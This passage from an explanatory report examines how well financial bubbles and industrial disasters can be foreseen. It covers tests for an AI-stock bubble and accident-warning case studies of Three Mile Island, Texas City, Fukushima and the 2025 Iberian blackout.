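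The investment firm GMO (2026) reports a base rate that seems much more decisive. It examined more than 300 "two-sigma" bubbles, in which a price rose at least two standard deviations above its trend. In large developed share markets, all but one of these bubbles eventually broke and fell back to the earlier trend, as in the United States after 1929, 1972 and 2000. The exception is the American peak of December 2021, after which GMO found that prices had still not fully returned to trend more than four years later. The rule sets no time limit, so investors cannot use it to decide when to sell, and a bubble that has not yet broken is hard to distinguish from a lasting change in the trend.

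Valuations have a similar weakness. According to The Economist's *How to spot a bubble*, a high price relative to earnings predicts low returns over ten years fairly well but is useless over one year. When the article was published, the S&P 500 had been more expensive relative to ten years of real earnings only in 1999 and 2000.

### The boom in AI shares

The rise in the shares of companies linked to artificial intelligence gave forecasters a case whose outcome they did not know. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, looked for explosive growth in the share prices of 12 companies. They estimated a coefficient relating each day's price to the previous day's, a different approach from LPPLS. In an ordinary random walk the coefficient is 1, and a past rise neither grows nor fades. If it is above 1, the price tends to move further and further from where it started.

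Changes in volatility can distort such tests, since a turbulent period may look like explosive growth. An older version that assumes constant volatility detected exuberance in 11 of the 12 companies between 2022 and 2026. Sarkar and Wells allowed volatility to vary and found exuberance in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. In their May 2026 paper, they described the episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron as ongoing since September or October 2025. They found no exuberance in the Nasdaq index as a whole.

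Their method dates the start and end of a bubble, but it identifies the end only after it has happened. When they applied it to the Nasdaq of the 1990s, it dated the start to April 1995 and the collapse to September 2000. An investor who sold at the start would have waited more than five years for the fall. A "collapse" is also not necessarily a crash. They dated the end of Nvidia's episode to September 2024, but the company's share price reached about $147 that November, near the top of its range at the time. The method allows only one bubble per company, so it could not have detected a second one in Nvidia.

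Wang and Chen, also writing in May 2026, concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw signs of a bubble in highly valued private developers of AI models, application firms with thin profits and speculative data centres. The largest suppliers had strong revenues to support their prices, including $81.6 billion for Nvidia in a single quarter. Wang and Chen recommended using LPPLS alongside valuations, tests for explosive growth, measures of sentiment and an analysis of whether investment pays for itself, but as a diagnostic rather than a dated forecast.

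A paper by Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge estimated the probability of a bubble from newspaper articles instead of prices. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, they used a language model to identify substantive discussion of financial markets in about 468,000 of some 796,000 articles from *The Economist*. The model scored these for signs such as speculative stories, and three statistical models converted the scores into probabilities.

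The headline result was a 97 per cent probability for September 2026, the highest of three estimates. Grotteria and Othen (2026) repeated it in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, the school's own summary. The Russian state news agency Sputnik put the other two estimates at about 40 per cent in *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026). It also reported that the articles covered 1843 to 2013 and that the researchers extended the index to 2026, so the current reading depends on how well the extension matches the original. The models used the same scores, so the gap between 40 and 97 per cent shows how much the estimate depends on the weights.

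Roush's *Business journalists and bubbles* (2026) quotes the finding that press articles implied, on average, a 20 per cent chance of a major collapse within six months, about four times the historical frequency. The implied chance never fell below 12 per cent in 170 years. The level of alarm in the press is therefore a poor guide to crashes, but Grotteria and his co-authors found that an unusual rise in it was useful. CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that the index picked up 74 per cent of bubble periods when compared with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, and reduced the error in forecasting the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11 per cent. That reduction leaves most of the uncertainty in place, and the detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

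On 27 November 2026, CFi.CN reported that Nvidia's shares were about 48 per cent below their peak and that the Nasdaq index had also dropped sharply. Nvidia's fall was a crash by almost any definition, but only for one company, not the whole market.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble*, reports that Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, said in January that the market was "not yet" in a bubble but put the odds at 70 per cent by 18 November, partly because well-informed investors were getting out of shares. His reasoning may be sound, but an estimate raised so late in the year is a weaker test of foresight than the same estimate would have been in January.

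None of these assessments of the AI boom named a date for its end. Sarkar and Wells gave starting dates, Wang and Chen described which parts of the industry looked fragile, and Grotteria and his co-authors estimated the chance that a bubble existed in September. Of the methods applied to these markets, only LPPLS is designed to produce a critical date. An LPPLS forecast window for Nvidia or the Nasdaq, sealed in the summer of 2026, would have tested the method far better than any fit made now.

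## What accident investigations show about warnings

Price and loss records leave out most of what people knew before a disaster. Accident investigators can interview staff, read internal letters and recover control-room data, so they can establish the order of events and who had received which warning. Sociologists have used their reports to explain why organisations so often fail to act on warnings.

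### Why warnings go unused

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after studying the Three Mile Island accident for the presidential commission. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Coupling is tight when one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to pause, improvise or substitute a part. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so its mistakes seldom spread, while a dam has tight coupling but fairly simple interactions.

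A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that some accidents there are unavoidable. Sooner or later a few small failures will combine in a way nobody imagined, and the plant will react faster than its staff can work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. His theory can be used to predict which technologies will have these accidents, but not how any particular one will unfold. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions of their own.

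The British sociologist Barry Turner studied the reports of public inquiries. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he argued that disasters incubate for years, while events that contradict the official view of the danger accumulate unnoticed. Different people each hold part of the evidence, and managers dismiss complaints from outsiders. In *The Dynamics of Crisis Lifecycle for Emergency Management*, Laugé, Sarriegi and Torres link his work with Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. She found that engineers came to accept more and more damage to the shuttle's seals because each flight had returned safely. If Turner is right, someone who pooled the evidence could recognise the danger long before the final trigger.

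People may also hide what they know. Chernov (2015), in *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, a thesis that Sornette supervised, examined 45 major disasters, from Bhopal and Chernobyl to the subprime mortgage crisis. He found more than 30 recurring reasons why accurate information about risks did not reach the people who needed it, whether by accident or through deliberate distortion. *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (Chernov and Sornette, 2016) includes much of this work. A forecasting model that relies on a company's own reports will therefore miss whatever its staff leave out.

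Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, they found constant training, overlapping checks and serious attention to small anomalies. In an emergency, whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. The record of these high-reliability organisations suggests that tight coupling and complexity do not make disaster certain. But a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of an event expected once in a century. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, found a series of near-accidents, and sided mostly with Perrow.

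### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

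Emergency pumps came on to replace the lost water. The operators saw the level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and concluded that there was too much water, so they cut the flow. After about 100 minutes they stopped the last main circulation pumps, and the top of the core boiled dry. The hot metal around the fuel then reacted with steam, giving off heat that sped up the reaction. Someone closed a backup valve after two hours and 22 minutes, but about half the core eventually melted.

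The same kind of valve had stuck open on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators there also cut the emergency water. The core was unharmed because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Early in 1978, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same event at full power could uncover the core, and asked the company to send its customers new instructions. It had not done so by March 1979. The presidential commission found that valves of this type had stuck open nine times by then.

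These two accidents support Bak's claim that a large event can begin exactly like a small one. They also show why the state of the system matters, since the Ohio reactor had far less heat to remove and its operators had more time. Anyone who knew the reactor's power and the position of the valve could have told the dangerous case from the mild one.

Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, used Davis-Besse to argue that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because the manufacturer had a specific warning and mishandled it. Perrow thought that such signals look like background noise until an accident shows what they meant. Hopkins's argument is stronger, because the engineer's memo described the mechanism more than a year before the accident.

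### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower 52 metres tall. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, they pumped in liquid for about three hours with the outlet closed. The level gauge covered only the bottom three metres and showed a slowly falling level while the tower filled almost to the top, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. When the operators opened the outlet, the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the liquid coming in, which made the contents expand. This is an example of the hidden interactions that Perrow described.

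Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. It formed a vapour cloud that exploded and killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers that the company had placed close to the unit.

The Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable vapour in eight earlier incidents since 1994. Liquid had risen too high in most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. Two months before the explosion, consultants had reported that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe.

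The accident was more like a sandpile building up than a chain of steadily growing failures. The danger increased for three hours without causing any damage, and the operators could have removed it by draining the tower. Once the liquid reached the top, the release took only minutes. The size of the loss then depended on where people happened to be sitting, which a cascade model of the equipment would leave out.

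### Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and its diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled most of the generators, switchboards and batteries. Reactor 1 lost its cooling almost at once, but the staff believed for hours that an emergency condenser was still working, and the core began to melt that evening. Reactors 2 and 3 had steam-driven pumps that lasted longer, and their cores melted over the next three days. A hydrogen explosion at Reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid for the neighbouring reactors.

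The operator, TEPCO, originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, then raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake specialists said that a large tsunami could originate anywhere along the trench off that coast. TEPCO's engineers applied this assumption in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method further and postponed any new defences. TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. The Japanese parliament's commission called the disaster "man-made".

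The operator of the Tokai plant, further south, acted sooner and raised the wall around its seawater pumps after a new tsunami estimate by the local government. The work was unfinished when the tsunami came and one pump flooded, but the others kept the reactor cool.

*Thinking the unthinkable*, a European study of industrial accidents caused by natural hazards, argues that calling such accidents black swans weakens prevention, because people already regard them as acts of God for which nobody is responsible. The criticism applies to Fukushima, where the company's own engineers had calculated a wave about as high as the one that struck.

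The Fukushima Daiichi accident fits the simple cascade model badly. If four barriers each fail one time in ten, independently, all four fail one time in 10,000. If a single flood disables them together, the chance of losing all four is the chance of the flood. Such outside causes dominate the nuclear risk that Sornette and Ayoub estimated. Instruments inside the plant would have shown nothing unusual on the morning of 11 March. The runaway began only after the flood, when the cores had lost their cooling.

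### The Iberian blackout, 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, led by two chairmen from unaffected countries, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, with no single root cause.

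The central problem was high voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a transmission line tends to raise the voltage when it carries little current and lower it when it carries a lot. Power stations can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Conventional stations adjust how much they absorb as the voltage changes. Spanish rules instead made wind and solar plants absorb it in a fixed proportion to their output, so any plant that cut its output or disconnected stopped holding the voltage down. The voltage then rose, and automatic protection disconnected more plants.

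Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives this sequence from the final report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth, mainly in Iberia |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing between Iberia and the rest of Europe |
| from 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
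| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails |

In Spain's April 2025 blackout, the second loss of generation came 19 seconds after the first and the third a second later, too fast for people to stop the cascade. Spanish operators switched their shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58 per cent of that capacity was connected when the voltage began to rise. At 12:26 they had arranged for a gas-fired plant in the south to start running from 14:00, because it needed an hour and a half to get ready. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025)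 reports that Spain's deputy prime minister, Sara Aagesen, thought earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return.

The case is the closest of the four to a textbook cascade, since each failure directly raised the chance of the next. Unlike in the OPA model, however, the grid was not overloaded. To calm the swings, the operators had reconnected lines and cut exports, which reduced the current in each line and raised the voltage. The grid was therefore getting safer by the usual measure of stress, which is how close the lines are to their limits. The emergency plan then disconnected customers, as it would after an ordinary power shortage, and Bialek notes that this removed still more absorption of reactive power.

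There was also very little margin for error. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts. Some generators were allowed to disconnect above that voltage, and others were set to disconnect below it. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Several warnings preceded the 2025 Iberian blackout. The Spanish government's report of June 2025 lists episodes of unstable voltage that companies reported for 31 January, 19 March, and 22 and 24 April. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, describes the 22 April episode, when voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed 440 kilovolts in places. Some grid users lost their connection, but no one published a full report on the episode. On the evening before the blackout,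 one of the generators chosen to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable and the operator did not schedule a replacement, which left fewer such generators running than on any other day in 2025 up to then.

The companies and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, blame one another, so their evidence calls for caution. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and the regulator has opened proceedings against both companies and Red Eléctrica. According to apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A*, Endesa's chief executive told the Senate that, after an event early in the year, Red Eléctrica had declined to convene the group that analyses incidents. Recordings of calls are harder to dispute. In one from 31 January, published by Catalan News in *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026), control-room staff called the swing "very large" and said all the distributors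 had seen it. This looks more like Turner's incubation than concealment, because many people knew of the swings but nobody worked out what they implied.

Official thresholds did not help to warn of the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. According to an extract from the final report, published on the blog gruizlegal (2026) in *Informe final sobre el apagón*, none of the oscillations before the blackout met the criteria of the European incident scale. Even during the collapse, Spain's excess voltage did not count as a violation, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale required more than 30. Rouco, Echavarren and Lobato (2026), in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, conclude that simply watching the voltage curve would not have revealed the instability. They propose alarms based on how fast the voltage changes and on the frequencies present in its fluctuations.

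### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the relevant warnings easy to pick out. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told the outcome judged it more likely than people who were not, and thought they would have expected it anyway. TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate stands out now, but in 2008 it was one of several figures that rested on disputed assumptions.

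A more serious limitation is that investigators choose cases because a disaster happened. Chernov, Sornette and colleagues (2022), in *Causes of Failures in Intra-Organizational Risk Transmission*, found one cause of poor communication in 18 of 20 disasters. If half of all companies without disasters have the same fault, a company with it is about 1.8 times as likely as average to have a disaster, which would raise a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 560. If nine in ten companies without disasters have it, the fault is useless as a warning, although fixing it may still be worthwhile.

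For Three Mile Island, we can roughly compare how often the fault led to disaster with how often it didn't. The valve stuck open nine times without a meltdown, and the tenth time the core melted, so the fault deserved urgent attention even though it usually ended harmlessly. Spain had at least four episodes of unstable voltage in 2025 before the blackout, but nobody has published a count of similar episodes in earlier years.

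Successful prevention makes it even harder to count warnings as hits or misses. In October 2025, Brussels Signal's *Spain at urgent risk of new blackout grid operator warns* reported that Red Eléctrica had seen abrupt voltage changes for two weeks and feared another large blackout. None had followed by the time of Bialek's talk in 2026. The warning may have been false, or the operator's precautions may have prevented a blackout, but a simple tally would count both cases the same way.

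### Counting near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to learn from events that stopped short of disaster. Its analysts read the reports that plants must file and use PSA models to estimate each event's chance of ending in core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The estimate for the 1977 event at Davis-Besse was about 7 per cent, though analysts calculated it only after Three Mile Island. The plant had another precursor in 2002, when inspectors found that acid had corroded a hole through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

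The programme partly addresses the objection about missing comparisons because it includes hundreds of events that did no harm. It also ranks them, so a valve stuck open during a shutdown counts less than one stuck open at full power. But the ranking depends on the model, and a sequence the model omits gets no score. Wheatley and colleagues note that only the United States has made such results public.

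Other records are less useful for prediction. The International Nuclear Event Scale rates a near miss at most 3 out of 7, however close it came to an accident. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that an event with a one in ten chance of becoming a level 7 accident should rate about 6 on risk alone. Operators' own files contain thousands of smaller events that are never reported outside the company. Reporting also varies by region. North America supplied 55 per cent of the events in the Wheatley database that might have affected reactor safety, but only 29 per cent of the world's operating experience. A country with many recorded near misses may therefore just report more of them.

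American aviation addressed this problem after a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the government started a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report directly to the regulator that could punish them. The system can spread a warning quickly, which nobody did after Davis-Besse, but it can't establish how often a problem occurs because reporting is voluntary.

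### Heinrich's triangle

The accident triangle that Mauro and colleagues defended dates from 1931, when Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. His ratio referred to similar accidents involving the same person. Frank Bird later analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from nearly 300 companies and found ten minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury. Many safety managers took these triangles to mean that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

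Critics reply that Heinrich's original data have disappeared, and that a stable ratio across an industry does not mean small accidents predict large ones at a given site. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year, 90 of them from slips and falls. Better flooring and boots might prevent 80 of these without changing the risk of an explosion.

The Safety Board found that the Texas City refinery's recorded injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and far below the average for American refineries. Three workers died in accidents there that year, and the explosion followed in March 2005. The low injury rate had reassured managers, although it did not measure the risk of an explosion.

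This evidence is consistent with a weaker version of Heinrich's idea, that small events can warn of large ones when they share a mechanism, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the earlier vapour releases at Texas City did. On the Safety Board's recommendation, the oil industry adopted a standard in 2010 that counts leaks of hazardous material in tiers, from large releases down to failures of safety equipment. These tiers also form a triangle, but one built from events that can lead to explosions. Testing whether the lower tiers predict the top one is difficult because a single refinery has very few large releases. Analysts would have to combine data from many refineries, and a site that reports its small leaks diligently could then look more dangerous than one that hides them.
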